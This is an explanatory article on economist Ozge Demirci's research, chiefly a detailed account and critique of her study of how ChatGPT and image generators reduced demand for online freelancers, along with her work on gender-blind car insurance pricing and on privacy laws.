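# Ozge Demirci's Research on Digital Platforms, Algorithms and Generative AI's Effects on Work

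## Education, academic posts and the collaboration with Hannane and Zhu

Ozge Demirci is an economist who studies digital platforms, algorithms and artificial intelligence. She is an Assistant Professor in Marketing at Imperial College London's business school. Outside her field, she is probably best known for *Who is AI replacing?* (2025), an article she wrote with Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu. The three measured how demand for online freelancers changed after the release of ChatGPT and text-to-image programs. They found that job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to posts for more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. The study was among the first to measure this change in employers' demand. Demirci has also written about pricing algorithms in car insurance and about privacy rules.

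### Warwick, Harvard and Imperial

Demirci took her PhD in economics at the University of Warwick. In February 2022 she completed a preliminary draft of *Gender-Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), a study of a California rule on car insurance, and in it she thanked Manuel Bagues, Mirko Draca and Ludovica Gazze for their mentorship. She had graduated by March 2023, when Warwick congratulated her on winning the CESifo Distinguished Affiliate Award in the economics of digitization for a paper on the same rule. CESifo, an international network of economists based in Munich, gives the award to a young economist for the best paper at its area conferences. A committee judges the work's originality, policy relevance and quality of exposition.

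The first post that Imperial College London lists after her doctorate is a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard Business School, from August 1, 2023 to September 1, 2024. She started her job at Imperial the day the fellowship ended. At Harvard she belonged to the Customer Intelligence Lab of the Digital Data Design Institute, since renamed the HBS AI Institute.

Before its journal publication, the freelancing study was public mostly during Demirci's year at Harvard, so news reports attach different universities to it. Workplace Insight's *GenAI is already driving down demand for freelancers*, for example, credits the research to Imperial, Harvard and the German Institute for Economic Research, and describes Demirci as a Harvard fellow about to join Imperial. The journal lists only her Imperial affiliation.

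Demirci is an economist in a marketing group. Imperial does not give a reason for the placement, but her research fits the field well. Marketing scholars study how consumers choose and how firms set prices, advertise and design what they sell, and quantitative marketing uses much the same statistical methods as economics. Imperial describes Demirci's central interest as how new digital technologies influence the behavior of consumers and firms. She looks for quasi-experiments, which are events such as a new law or a product launch that affect some people and leave others largely unaffected, so that she can compare the two groups without running an experiment. Zhu, who works in the same department, also holds a doctorate in economics. Duncan Simester, the marketing editor at the journal Management Science, accepted the freelancing study, *Who Is AI Replacing?*, for publication.

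Imperial says Demirci's research "has been nominated for and received several awards" and names four. This wording does not make clear whether she won all four. Two are prizes for doctoral dissertations, one from the American Statistical Association and the other, the John A. Howard/AMA award, from the American Marketing Association. The others are the Emerging Scholar Award in Discrimination and Diversity and the CESifo Distinguished Affiliate Award.

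Warwick's announcement settles the CESifo award, which she won. For the other three, the phrase leaves open whether she won or was nominated.

### The joint article and its authors

The freelancing study first circulated in late 2023. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) then posted a revised draft, dated February 21, 2024, on SSRN, a website where social scientists share papers before journal publication. Management Science accepted the paper on June 30, 2024, published it online on January 24, 2025 and included it in the October 2025 issue. The data end in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release and more than two years before that issue.

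In the abstract of the February 2024 draft, Demirci and colleagues reported the fall in job posts and its link with Google searches about ChatGPT. In the CESifo working paper, they added that freelancers faced more competition for the posts that remained, and that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid. The journal abstract includes the same additions. They have also released replication files. For general readers, the three wrote *How GenAI Is Already Impacting the Labor Market?*, which Harvard Business Review published in November 2024.

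No public source explains how the three came to work together. Their names are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't indicate who led the project or who did which part. Their other research shows what each of them knew beforehand.

Jonas Hannane was a doctoral student in the Firms and Markets Department of DIW Berlin, the German Institute for Economic Research, and at the Technical University of Berlin. He defended his dissertation, "Three Essays on the Economics of Digitization", on October 8, 2024 (DIW Berlin, 2024). Tomaso Duso and Hannes Ullrich supervised it, and the three authors thank both men in the February 2024 draft of the freelancing study, which formed part of the dissertation. In December 2025, DIW Berlin reported that the study had won Hannane a best paper award for junior scholars from his faculty at the university.

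Of the three, Hannane had the most visible background in how freelancing sites work. His *Advertising in Online Labor Markets* (2024) addresses a problem for newcomers, who are rarely hired without ratings and cannot get ratings without being hired. In theory, a skilled newcomer might pay for advertising, and employers might take this as a sign of quality because a poor worker would have less hope of earning the money back. Using transaction records from a major platform, Hannane found that newer freelancers did tend to advertise. But after accounting for the extra visibility an ad brings, he found that employers disliked ads, and disliked them more when the freelancer was new and unrated. New freelancers who advertised did not do significantly better in the long run than similar ones who did not. He also co-wrote a study of web tracking, which found that companies can predict consumers'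 profiles considerably better when they combine browsing records with demographic data, as Google, Facebook and Amazon can.

Xinrong Zhu is an Assistant Professor of Marketing at Imperial College London and has a doctorate from the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Imperial lists her fields as quantitative marketing, retail analytics, policy evaluation and empirical industrial organization, the branch of economics that uses data to study how firms compete. Much of her work concerns which products shops stock, including the effect of category captaincy contracts on the entry of new products. Under these contracts, a retailer lets one leading supplier help manage a whole product category, including its rivals' goods. She also studies how policy changes, new technology and marketing affect what consumers do. Zhu lists causal inference, text analytics and machine learning among her methods. All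 three are useful in a study that sorts more than a million job posts by the skills required and then looks for the effect of a single product launch.

Demirci had already used a similar design in her insurance research. Like Hannane, she has also studied freelancing platforms, and she has her own working paper on discrimination on them.

### The essay writers of Kenya

In an article for Imperial College London, Zhu described how the research began. Early in 2023, the team learned that freelance writers in Kenya were struggling. These writers had for years supported themselves and their families by ghostwriting essays for students in the United States. Within a few months of ChatGPT's launch, the students were turning to it instead, and demand for the writers and their pay dropped. The team wanted to know who else was losing work this way.

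Zhu does not name the news report the team read, but journalists covered the trade in some detail that year. Rest of World, a news site about technology outside the West, interviewed a 27-year-old writer named Collins in central Kenya. He had made $900 to $1,200 a month in 2022. By the time of the interview he was making $500 to $800, and his assignments had dropped from 50–70 to 30–40. Collins blamed ChatGPT, but he was also using it himself to produce text he used to buy from other freelancers. Another writer, Wade Brian, had handled up to 60 assignments a month and got barely ten in March.

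But John Kamau, who had written for students since 2014, expected the work to continue, because editing AI text to avoid detection takes time and effort. Some early signs supported him. In Context's 2023 article *Why pay ghost writers in Kenya when AI can do your essays?*, a writer named Langat recalled that incomes fell sharply at the start of the year, when everyone rushed to try the new tools, and then recovered as lecturers learned to recognize machine-written essays. An American student told Context that he had gone back to human writers in Africa after an essay he wrote with ChatGPT was returned.

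The recovery did not last. In September 2026 The Next Web's *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022* summarized a New York Times investigation in Nairobi. Researchers had estimated that at least 40,000 people in the city wrote essays for pay at the peak, early in the decade. The business has since shrunk to almost nothing. Kamau was right that most of the remaining jobs involve editing AI-written papers to get past detection software, but this work supports far fewer people than essay writing did.

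In early 2023, though, an economist could not tell from stories like these what had caused the loss of work. Adrian Nyanga, another writer in the Rest of World report, pointed out that many people had joined the industry in the previous few years and that jobs were already getting harder to find. Other kinds of online work had begun to shrink long before ChatGPT. The Next Web reported that a Kenyan transcriber began getting fewer jobs in 2017. A writer who loses half his assignments cannot tell how much of the loss is due to ChatGPT and how much to new competitors or a slow season. To separate these causes, a researcher needs records of many jobs of different kinds from before and after ChatGPT's launch.

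### The setting and the method

An online labor market, such as Upwork, Freelancer.com or Fiverr, is a website where employers post short remote jobs and freelancers bid for them. On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, which they do not name, an employer describes the task, lists the skills it requires and gives a minimum and a maximum budget. Freelancers whose profiles include those skills reply with a price and a time frame, and the employer chooses among them or invites someone directly. In the study's data, employers awarded as few as a quarter of the jobs they posted. The jobs range from brief data entry to complex software development. Demirci and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2020 online labor markets had provided work to 8.5 million people worldwide, 2.3 million of them full time.

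Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which generates text and code, on November 30, 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Image generators such as DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion came out around the same time.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu give two reasons why freelancing sites suit a study of generative AI's early effects. The jobs are small, short and self-contained, much like the tasks for which people typically used AI tools. The ties between employer and worker are also loose, so employers can easily withdraw a post or hire someone else when their needs change. Ordinary employment, by contrast, involves contracts, regulation and often unions. Zhu raises this difference in her article for Imperial and leaves open whether generative AI has a stronger effect among freelancers than in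 traditional workplaces.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu used difference-in-differences to separate ChatGPT's effect from other influences on job posts. The method compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weekly posts for writing jobs fall from 100 to 70 after ChatGPT's release, while those for data entry fall from 100 to 90. A weak economy or a holiday season should reduce both kinds of post, so the researcher uses the drop of 10 in data entry to estimate how far writing posts would have fallen without ChatGPT, and attributes the other 20 to ChatGPT.

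The study's results are always relative to a comparison group, which consists of data entry, audio services and video services. Its 21% figure is the fall in writing, software and engineering posts beyond the fall in that group. Retellings can easily omit this comparison, as when Workplace Insight reported that those posts had fallen by 21% compared with the period before ChatGPT.

The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have moved in step without ChatGPT. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved together before the event, which would support the assumption. The comparison group also has to be largely unaffected by ChatGPT. If ChatGPT took over some data entry as well, the comparison group's decline would include part of its effect, and the estimate would be too low.

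Demirci used this method before ChatGPT existed. In her 2022 draft on car insurance, she compared the gap between young men's and young women's premiums in California, which had just banned pricing by gender, with the same gap in states where the rules had not changed.

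## Research on pricing algorithms, discrimination and privacy

Before the ChatGPT study, Demirci mainly studied how companies respond when a law takes information away from them. Since 2019, California has barred car insurers from considering a driver's gender when they set premiums. In her 2022 draft, she examines whether this closed the price gap between young men and young women, and whether insurers began to rely on other facts that correlate with gender. A later paper on privacy laws is about consumers, who gained more control over what companies know about them. Both studies use a new law as a quasi-experiment.

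### California's ban on gender in car insurance

California law requires insurers to base premiums mainly on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience, in that order. They may also use other factors that the state's insurance commissioner approves, which included gender until January 1, 2019. The California Department of Insurance's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2018) gives several grounds for removing gender. Some insurers had found that women were the higher risk, while others had found that men were, so the link between gender and accidents looked doubtful. Drivers also have no control over their gender. In addition, Californians would soon be able to choose a "nonbinary" driver's license, a category for which insurers had no claims history.

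Gender matters most to an insurer that knows little else about a driver. In Demirci's data, men under 25 paid about 14% more than women of the same age, while older men and women, who have years of accidents and claims for an insurer to look at, paid nearly the same. Economists call it statistical discrimination when a firm judges a person partly by the average of their group. This can be accurate on average and still overcharge a careful young man.

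Demirci got data on premiums from the Consumer Expenditure Survey, a national household survey, using responses from about 125,000 people who bought car insurance between 2010 and 2020. She collected the pricing formulas from filings that insurers must submit to state regulators, which list every factor, the risk score for each category and the rule that turns scores into a price. Researchers can rarely see inside a pricing algorithm, so these filings make car insurance an unusually good place to study one.

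She then measured how the gap between young men's and young women's premiums changed. Within California, she compared this change with the change among older drivers, for whom gender had made little difference. After accounting for car model, marital status and similar traits, young men had paid roughly 12% more than young women, and the rule cut this gap by about 6 percentage points. She also compared young Californians with young drivers in states that still allowed pricing by gender. In that comparison, the gap fell by about 4 points, but without the adjustments the estimate is only 1 point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The draft's introduction reports a fall of 8 points, while its abstract reports 6.

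On these figures, the rule narrowed the gap by up to half. Part of the remaining gap may be due to timing. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Guide to Removing Gender as a Rating Factor from Personal Auto Programs*, insurers had until July 1, 2019 to file plans without gender, so some of the premiums that Demirci counts as "after" the rule probably still reflected gender.

### How a proxy variable brings gender back

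Demirci's own explanation is that insurers found substitutes for gender. A proxy variable is a permitted piece of information that partly reveals a forbidden one. In her model, an insurer estimates a driver's risk as a weighted average:

expected risk = γ × (signal from the driver's own record) + (1 − γ) × (average risk of the driver's group)

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. If the law hides the driver's group, the insurer can use other traits to estimate the probability that the driver belongs to it, and replace the true group average with a probability-weighted one. The price gap between men and women should then shrink, unless the other traits identify gender perfectly, and traits correlated with gender should gain weight in the formula.

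For example, suppose an insurer covers 100 young men, who cost it an average of $1,200 each a year, and 100 young women, who cost it $800. Men drive 80 of the 100 pickups and 20 of the 100 hatchbacks. The type of car doesn't itself affect risk, but pickup drivers still cost the insurer an average of $1,120 a year (80% of $1,200 plus 20% of $800), while hatchback drivers cost it $880.

| Driver | Gender allowed | No gender, car ignored | No gender, car used |
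|---|---|---|---|
| Man, pickup | $1,200 | $1,000 | $1,120 |
| Woman, pickup | $800 | $1,000 | $1,120 |
| Man, hatchback | $1,200 | $1,000 | $880 |
| Woman, hatchback | $800 | $1,000 | $880 |

If the insurer prices by car, men pay $1,072 on average and women $928, so the gap falls from $400 to $144. A woman with a pickup pays $320 more than before, although her driving has not changed. If men drove all the pickups and women all the hatchbacks, the full $400 gap would return. This can happen without anyone at the insurer intending it, because a statistical model without gender attributes to the pickup the risk it used to attribute to men.

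To find real proxies, Demirci used a national travel survey and four prediction methods to identify traits that predicted being a man under 25. These included driving a Ford F-series or Ram pickup. She grouped such vehicles as "young male cars" and followed their risk scores in the insurers' filings. Before the rule, insurers scored these cars about 7% riskier than gender-neutral cars, which young men were no more likely to drive than anyone else. Afterwards the difference was about 14%. Pickup owners' premiums also rose by about 9% relative to those of other Californians, while owners of gender-neutral cars saw no significant change.

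This is the basis for Demirci's statement that drivers of certain models pay up to 10% more whatever their gender or driving record. The premium estimates do not account for accident records, but her point follows from the formula, which applies a model's risk score to everyone who insures that model, including a woman who has never had an accident.

The evidence that insurers raised these scores because of the rule is weaker than the evidence that the gap narrowed. The pickup estimate uses only Californian drivers, so it would include any nationwide increase in the cost of insuring pickups in 2019. Demirci also looked for traits that signal a young man among drivers of all ages, so a car may have qualified because it signals youth more than gender. One would expect being single to signal a young man too, but single drivers' premiums did not rise after the rule.

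The California Department of Insurance explained that, in the filing that removed gender, an insurer could change only the scores of factors it had previously combined with gender. Insurers could not combine car model with gender, so any increase in the scores for pickups must have come through other filings. Demirci's draft does not identify those filings or their dates.

Still, Demirci points to similar effects in research on "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records early in a job application. Some studies found that employers then used race to guess who might have a record, and Black men received fewer interviews. She also cites a possible remedy proposed by the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor in 2011. The analyst keeps the forbidden trait in the model while estimating the effects of the other variables, then gives every customer the same average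 value for that trait. In the invented example, the type of car would turn out to have no effect of its own, and everyone would pay $1,000. But the insurer would have to keep collecting data on gender to use this method.

### The later version of the insurance paper

*Can Gender-Blind Algorithmic Pricing Eliminate the Gender Gap?* is almost certainly the same study under a new title. CESifo used this title in its 2022 conference program, which lists Demirci among the candidates for the award she went on to win. The University of Warwick's summary of the winning paper describes the same kind of ban and the same main result, that algorithms charged significantly more for traits associated with young men after the ban. The summary gives no percentages, so it doesn't show whether the winning paper kept the inconsistent figures from the 2022 draft.

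Demirci also won an award for a dissertation with the paper's new title. The American Marketing Association's *2023 John A. Howard/AMA Doctoral Dissertation Award Winner and Honorable Mentions Announced* lists her as the winner, which resolves the doubt left by Imperial's wording. Imperial still lists the study as a working paper.

### Privacy laws and the willingness to share data

New privacy laws took effect in California and Virginia on January 1, 2023. They let residents correct the data that companies hold about them and opt out of its sale, and they require companies to explain more clearly what they collect. Clearer explanations might make people more guarded by reminding them how much companies know, or the legal protection might reassure people and lead them to share more.

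Demirci, Israeli and Ascarza (2025), in *In Privacy We Trust*, found that people shared more. Ayelet Israeli and Eva Ascarza are at Harvard Business School. The data came from an unnamed American app that gives users small rewards for uploading shopping receipts and earns money by sharing the data with brands and advertisers. The researchers followed 15,806 users who uploaded their first receipt in the first week of October 2022, tracking them for 21 weeks, until March 2023.

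The three used synthetic difference-in-differences, a variant of the usual method that gives more weight to users in other states whose combined uploads before the laws followed the same path as uploads in California and Virginia. It also gives more weight to the earlier weeks that best represent the later ones.

Uploads in the two states rose by 9.2% relative to the comparison group, or about 0.38 receipts per user per week. Users also shared receipts from a wider range of stores. Department store receipts rose by about 6.5%, but receipts from health-related shops, which can reveal more private matters, rose by only 1.7%. The share of users who linked an email or shopping account to let the app collect receipts automatically rose by about a third of a percentage point from a base of 3%. In slides on the study, Demirci and colleagues reported this last increase as 0.2 points.

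The direction of the main result is more certain than its size. A different estimator gives an increase of 5.4%, and a version that counts receipts directly gives an increase of 0.59 a week, or about 14%. The subgroup results are harder to reconcile with the main estimate of 9.2%, because both are smaller: nearly 7% among users who had uploaded little before the laws, and under 1% among the more active half. Demirci and colleagues caution that they construct a separate comparison group for each estimate, so the subgroup figures need not average to the overall one. This also means that the 9.2% depends a good deal on which users serve as the comparison.

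The authors also considered whether something other than the laws had raised uploads. People in the two states did not start spending more, according to the Consumer Expenditure Survey. The authors found no statistically significant change in the rewards the app offered users there, but this check is less conclusive because the estimates are imprecise. One estimate is an increase of 19,900 in the number of users who received offers, on a base of about 64,000, although a second method gives a change close to zero.

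To explain the increase, the authors returned to the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which records how many spending questions each person answered and whether they raised worries about privacy. After the laws took effect, people in California and Virginia became 5 percentage points less likely to raise such worries, from a base of about 14%. They also answered 1.45 percentage points more of the questions, from a base of 96%. As on the app, people who had previously shared the least changed the most. The state laws do not apply to this federal survey, so the authors conclude that the laws made people feel safer about sharing data in general.

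That conclusion is plausible, and the survey is the best evidence for it, but one result counts against it. Demirci and colleagues found no such change in the survey after California's earlier major privacy law took effect in 2020. They describe the 2023 law as a significant expansion, but it is still odd that the expansion reassured people when the original law had not. On the app, users in every state saw the updated interface, and only some disclosures were specific to a state. The comparison therefore reflects the effects of the legal rights, the publicity and those extra disclosures more than the effects of the new controls. Uploads began to rise two weeks before the laws took effect, which the researchers attribute to publicity.

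They also estimated that two extra reward points per offer, worth about a fifth of a cent, would have raised uploads by as much as the laws did. They conclude that privacy protections can be as influential as financial incentives. However, this incentive was very small, and shopping receipts are less sensitive than medical or financial records. The data also cover less than three months after the change, too short a period to show whether the increase lasted.

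### Other working papers

Demirci has two further working papers, which Imperial College London's page on her lists by title only. *Reducing Discrimination with Information* uses evidence from online freelancing platforms, and *Hybrid vs. In-person* examines how online access to lectures affects student behavior. Their subjects fit her other work, which is about how people respond to a change in information or access. In the study of ChatGPT and freelancers, the change came from a product launch rather than a law.

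## How the freelancing study measured the effect of generative AI

The detailed estimates below come from the February 2024 draft of the freelancing study, which describes the method in full. The main results did not change afterwards. In the journal abstract, Demirci and colleagues report the same falls of 21% for writing and coding and 17% for image work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites the published article for falls of 30% in writing, 21% in software and 10% in engineering, which also match the draft.

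### From job posts to job clusters

The data cover all posts on the platform from July 2021 to July 2023. They include each post's description, skill tags, budget, country and number of bids, and whether the employer hired anyone. The researchers measured posts because the number of jobs freelancers win also depends on the freelancers themselves. Zhu says in her article for Imperial College London that earlier research on accepted jobs might partly reflect freelancers' skills and quality.

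The draft's dataset has 1,386,642 posts, while Fast Company Middle East's *AI is already taking jobs, research shows* gives 1,388,711 for a later version. Zhu's article gives 1,725,587, which may include posts that the researchers later removed. The researchers left out the 1% of posts with the largest budgets, kept only the 61 countries with the most posts, and focused on fixed-price jobs, which made up about 80% of the rest.

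Employers on the platform used 2,712 different skill tags. Demirci and colleagues built a network in which each skill is a point, and the link between two skills is stronger the more often they appear in the same post. They then grouped the skills with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in large networks. The algorithm moves each skill into the neighboring group that most increases "modularity", a measure of how dense the links are within groups compared with the links between them. When no move increases modularity, it merges each group into a single point and repeats the process until modularity stops rising. The researchers assigned each post to the cluster that contained most of its skills, so a post asking for ghostwriting, copywriting and Excel would count as a writing job.

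The algorithm found 42 clusters. The authors dropped the rarest, which held less than 0.4% of posts, and merged three similar programming clusters, leaving 15. They used eight of these, with 1,218,463 posts from 541,828 employers, and gave a reason for leaving out each of the other seven:

- Legal work and accounting, because some posts require a professional license.
- Social media marketing, search engine optimization and statistical analysis, because posts for them were not moving in parallel with the comparison group before ChatGPT.
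- Translation, because Google Translate and similar tools had already affected it.
- Blockchain and cryptocurrency work, because that industry was in a slump.

The authors themselves sorted the eight clusters into three groups. They labeled writing, engineering, and software, app and web development "automation-prone", data entry, audio services and video services "manual-intensive", and graphic design and 3D modeling "image-generating". To check the first two labels, they matched each cluster to an occupation in Felten, Raj and Seamans's index of exposure to language models. Writers score 1.17, electrical engineers 0.90 and software developers 0.88, compared with 0.66 for video editors, 0.34 for sound technicians and 0.17 for data entry workers. The ordering supports the labels, although video editors score closer to software developers than to data entry workers. A high score also doesn't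 show whether language models would replace workers or help them.

### The regression

For the main estimate, the authors used this equation:

log(number of posts) = β × (Post × Treated) + cluster-country effect + week effect + error

Each observation is one job cluster in one country in one week, such as writing jobs posted from Canada in the first week of March 2023. The terms work as follows:

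- **Post** is 1 after ChatGPT's release and 0 before it. **Treated** is 1 for automation-prone jobs and 0 for manual-intensive jobs. Their product is therefore 1 only for automation-prone jobs after the release, and β measures how much further those jobs fell.
- The **cluster-country effect** is a separate constant for each type of job in each country. It absorbs lasting differences, such as American employers always posting more software jobs than Danish ones.
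- The **week effect** absorbs anything that moves all the jobs together, such as the Christmas holidays.
- The **error** is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The averages that the authors report are enough to reproduce the main results by hand. These are the average logs of weekly posts per country:

| Job cluster | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.23 | 1.74 | −0.49 |
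| Software, app and web development | 3.59 | 3.23 | −0.36 |
| Engineering | 1.10 | 0.86 | −0.24 |
| Data entry | 2.08 | 1.84 | −0.24 |
| Video services | 1.26 | 1.19 | −0.07 |
| Audio services | 0.63 | 0.56 | −0.07 |

In logs, writing posts fell by 0.49, while the three manual-intensive clusters fell by an average of 0.127, a gap of 0.363. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of −0.363 gives 0.70, so writing posts ended up about 30% lower than if they had followed the comparison group. The regression gives 30.37%. For all three automation-prone clusters together, β is −0.234, and e^−0.234 is 0.79, which corresponds to the 21% decrease in the study's abstract. The same calculation gives decreases of 20.62% for software and 10.42% for engineering, though the engineering estimate is not statistically significant.

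The regression gives every cluster and country equal weight, so a week of audio jobs in a small country counts as much as a week of software jobs in the United States. The 21% estimate is therefore an average across many markets, most of them small. For the platform as a whole, the share of posts in each cluster implies a relative fall of 17%, from about 3.8 automation-prone jobs for every manual-intensive one before ChatGPT to about 3.2 afterwards.

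### Estimates from other methods

Many small countries had no posts of a given type in a given week, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The number of observations shows that the authors kept these weeks, so they must have adjusted the counts, perhaps by adding 1 to each, but they don't explain how in the draft. Such adjustments can distort percentages when counts are small, so the authors also ran a negative binomial regression, which uses the counts directly. They also used two newer versions of difference-in-differences: Callaway and Sant'Anna's, which allows the effect to vary between groups and over time, and the synthetic version, which Demirci also used in her privacy research.

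The estimated falls, converted to percentages, are:

| Method | All automation-prone jobs | Writing | Software | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 30% | 21% | 10% |
| Negative binomial | 21% | 32% | 16% | 21% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 16% | 21% | 17% | 10% |
| Synthetic | 16% | 24% | 15% | 8% |

Writing fell most under every method. Engineering fell more than software in the negative binomial regression, so Demirci and colleagues are wrong to state that the whole ranking is the same across methods. They attribute that regression's larger estimate for engineering to the share of country-weeks with no engineering posts, which rose from about 48% before ChatGPT to about 55% afterwards. The negative binomial model captures this kind of decline better, so the 10% estimate for engineering may be too low.

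Among jobs paid by the hour, the fall in posts was about 14% and significant only at the 10% level. When the researchers added up posts across countries before running the regression, the fall was 25%.

### Image generators

For image work, the authors set the start date at July 20, 2022, when the first of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 was released to the public. Over the following year, posts for graphic design and 3D modeling fell 17% relative to the manual-intensive group (18% for graphic design and 16% for 3D modeling).

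Most of that year came after ChatGPT's release, so the estimate may include some of ChatGPT's effect. This is a concern for graphic design because the cluster's ten most common tags include HTML, PHP and WordPress, which are used to build websites. When Demirci and her coauthors used only data from before ChatGPT's release, the fall was about 13%. They attribute the smaller figure to the gradual adoption of image generators, which is also plausible. Either way, 13% is the cleaner estimate of the effect of image generators alone, though it covers only about four months.

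The image results also depend more on the method. Negative binomial regression gives a fall of 12% over the full period, while the Callaway and Sant'Anna method gives a fall of 10%, significant only at the 10% level. For 3D modeling alone, the Callaway and Sant'Anna method gives a statistically insignificant fall of 3% over the full period and a small, insignificant increase for the period before ChatGPT. Demand for graphic design fell significantly under all four methods, so the evidence that image generators reduced demand is much stronger for graphic design than for 3D modeling.

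### Google searches and the jobs that remained

If employers were replacing freelancers with ChatGPT, job posts should have fallen most for the types of work in which people were most interested in using it. To measure this interest, Demirci and her coauthors collected Google search volumes for phrases such as "ChatGPT writing" and "ChatGPT data entry". They then replaced the Treated term in the regression with an index of these searches, which runs from 0 to 100. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 20 points, was associated with 8.01% fewer posts.

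This supports their explanation, but it is not fully independent of the main result. Searches for the manual-intensive jobs stayed close to zero, so the test largely repeats the comparison between the two groups. Within the automation-prone group, the number of searches only partly matches the size of the fall. Writing had the most searches and the largest fall, but engineering had more searches than software and a smaller fall in the standard regression.

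Demirci and her coauthors then looked at how the remaining jobs had changed. They used only employers who had posted both before and after ChatGPT's release, about 35% of the sample, so that employers leaving the platform would not affect the results. Relative to manual-intensive jobs, automation-prone posts received 8.57% more bids, or about two more on an average of 26 per post. Employers' maximum budgets rose by 5.71%, or about $13 on an average of $222.

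The authors measured a job's complexity by the number of skill tags on its post. The draft's main text reports a 0.51% increase, but its appendix reports 2.18%. The higher figure is probably right, since The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* gives 2.18% for a later version. Even that is a very small change, about a tenth of a tag on a post that typically has five.

Zhu guesses that AI replaced the simpler, shorter jobs and left employers posting the harder ones, for which freelancers can charge more. If so, the higher budgets don't mean that freelancers earned more for the same work. The budget is also the most an employer offers to pay, so the final price may be lower.

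In the later version, the researchers also looked for new work that ChatGPT had created. According to The Decoder, they found 903 posts that required ChatGPT skills, 82% of them in software and web development. The 903 posts made up less than 0.1% of all posts.

### Problems with the comparison group

The 21% is a fall relative to manual-intensive posts, which also declined, so it is smaller than the actual drop in automation-prone posts. The average logs imply that, in a typical country, automation-prone posts fell by roughly 30% and manual-intensive posts by about 12%. A relative fall can also be larger than the actual drop. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) found that posts on another platform for jobs AI could replace fell by 7%, but by 25% relative to unaffected jobs, because demand for the unaffected jobs was growing.

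It is less clear why the manual-intensive posts fell. Data entry is the weakest member of the group, with posts falling by 0.24 in logs, exactly as much as in engineering. Perhaps ChatGPT was replacing some of this work too, since the cluster's common tags include web scraping and Visual Basic, both of which involve programming. The Felten index gives data entry a very low score, but the International Labour Organization's 2025 index puts data entry clerks among the workers with the highest potential for automation, according to The People Space's *What ILO’s Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*.

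Without data entry in the comparison group, the averages imply that automation-prone posts fell more, by about 25%. But the International Labour Organization assessed what AI could do in 2025, and very few people searched for "ChatGPT data entry" in early 2023, so the effect on data entry may have been small during the study.

Demirci and colleagues did not report a test without data entry, but they tried two other comparison groups. The first was "local jobs", which require someone to be physically present, so ChatGPT could not do them. Automation-prone posts fell by 31% relative to these jobs. This also suggests that 21% may be too low, but local jobs made up only about 1% of the sample and may have been recovering from the pandemic. The second group combined the manual-intensive jobs with legal work, accounting, social media marketing, search engine optimization and statistical analysis.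 Relative to this group, automation-prone posts fell by 22%.

### Earlier trends and other causes

Automation-prone jobs might already have been in decline before ChatGPT's release. To check this, the researchers compared the two groups month by month before the release and found no statistically significant difference in their paths (p = 0.18). They also ran a placebo test that treated November 2021 as the release date. It gave a coefficient of −0.068, which is not significant either.

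Still, −0.068 is more than a quarter of the main coefficient. A slow decline before ChatGPT's release would also help explain why two of the methods give 16%. The standard regression compares the months after the release with the average of the previous 17 months. The Callaway and Sant'Anna method compares them with the period just before the release, and the synthetic method can give more weight to the later pre-release weeks. If posts were already declining, these two methods would show a smaller fall than the standard regression. So 16% may be a better estimate than 21%, at least if the comparison group is sound.

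A slump among technology companies could also have reduced software posts around the same time. The authors dropped cryptocurrency work for a similar reason but kept software, and the week effects cannot remove a shock that hits only one type of job. This objection applies less to writing jobs. The authors also checked the five business and professional clusters they had left out. After ChatGPT's release, posts in these clusters hardly changed relative to manual-intensive jobs, which counts against a general decline in online office work. This result is also slightly awkward for the authors, because much legal and marketing work is writing, and one would expect ChatGPT to have reduced some of it.

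### Six clusters

The main regression has 39,528 observations, but they are far from independent. Anything that affects writing jobs, such as a change in how companies buy marketing copy, is likely to affect them in many countries and for many weeks. The authors account for this by clustering their standard errors by type of job. This is the right approach, but it leaves only six clusters in the main regression and four in each regression for a single type of job. (The draft mentions eight, but the number of observations implies six.)

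With six clusters, the 95% confidence interval for the 21% estimate runs from about 2% to 36%. This interval may be too narrow, because the usual formula tends to understate uncertainty when there are few clusters. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six clusters to label automation-prone, and two of them give a relative fall as large as the one Demirci and colleagues found. One is their own choice, and the other replaces engineering with data entry. A choice made at random would therefore have a 10% chance of giving so large a fall. Econometricians have developed methods for working with few clusters, but Demirci and colleagues cite no work on them in the published article.

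The wider comparison group raises the number of clusters to 11 and narrows the interval to between 10% and 33%. However, the authors had excluded three of the five added clusters because they were not moving in parallel with the manual-intensive jobs before ChatGPT.

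## What Demirci concludes about AI and work, and how later evidence compares

In *Generative AI is impacting jobs across sectors, report finds* (2024), an edited interview with the American business news program Marketplace, Demirci discussed what the freelancing study means for workers. She said the study covers only the first eight months after ChatGPT's release, so it captures the market's early response. Economists call it substitution when an employer uses AI in place of a worker, and augmentation when a worker uses AI to do more or better work. Demirci said that in the short term, substitution is the larger effect in automation-prone work such as writing.

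She also sees AI augmenting some work. Employers had begun to ask for ChatGPT skills, and she takes this to imply that workers who build AI into their skills "will not be replaced". In the longer run, she thinks the tools could take over repetitive tasks and leave people more time for creative and strategic ones. She thinks this would require firms to retrain their staff, and that those that do are the most likely to succeed.

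The study supports her view of short-term substitution much better than her view that adopters are safe. The number of posts requiring ChatGPT could only increase, because there were none before ChatGPT existed. The researchers found only 903, although Marketplace mentions thousands in its introduction. They also had data on what employers asked for but not on which freelancers used AI, so they could not check whether adopters did better.

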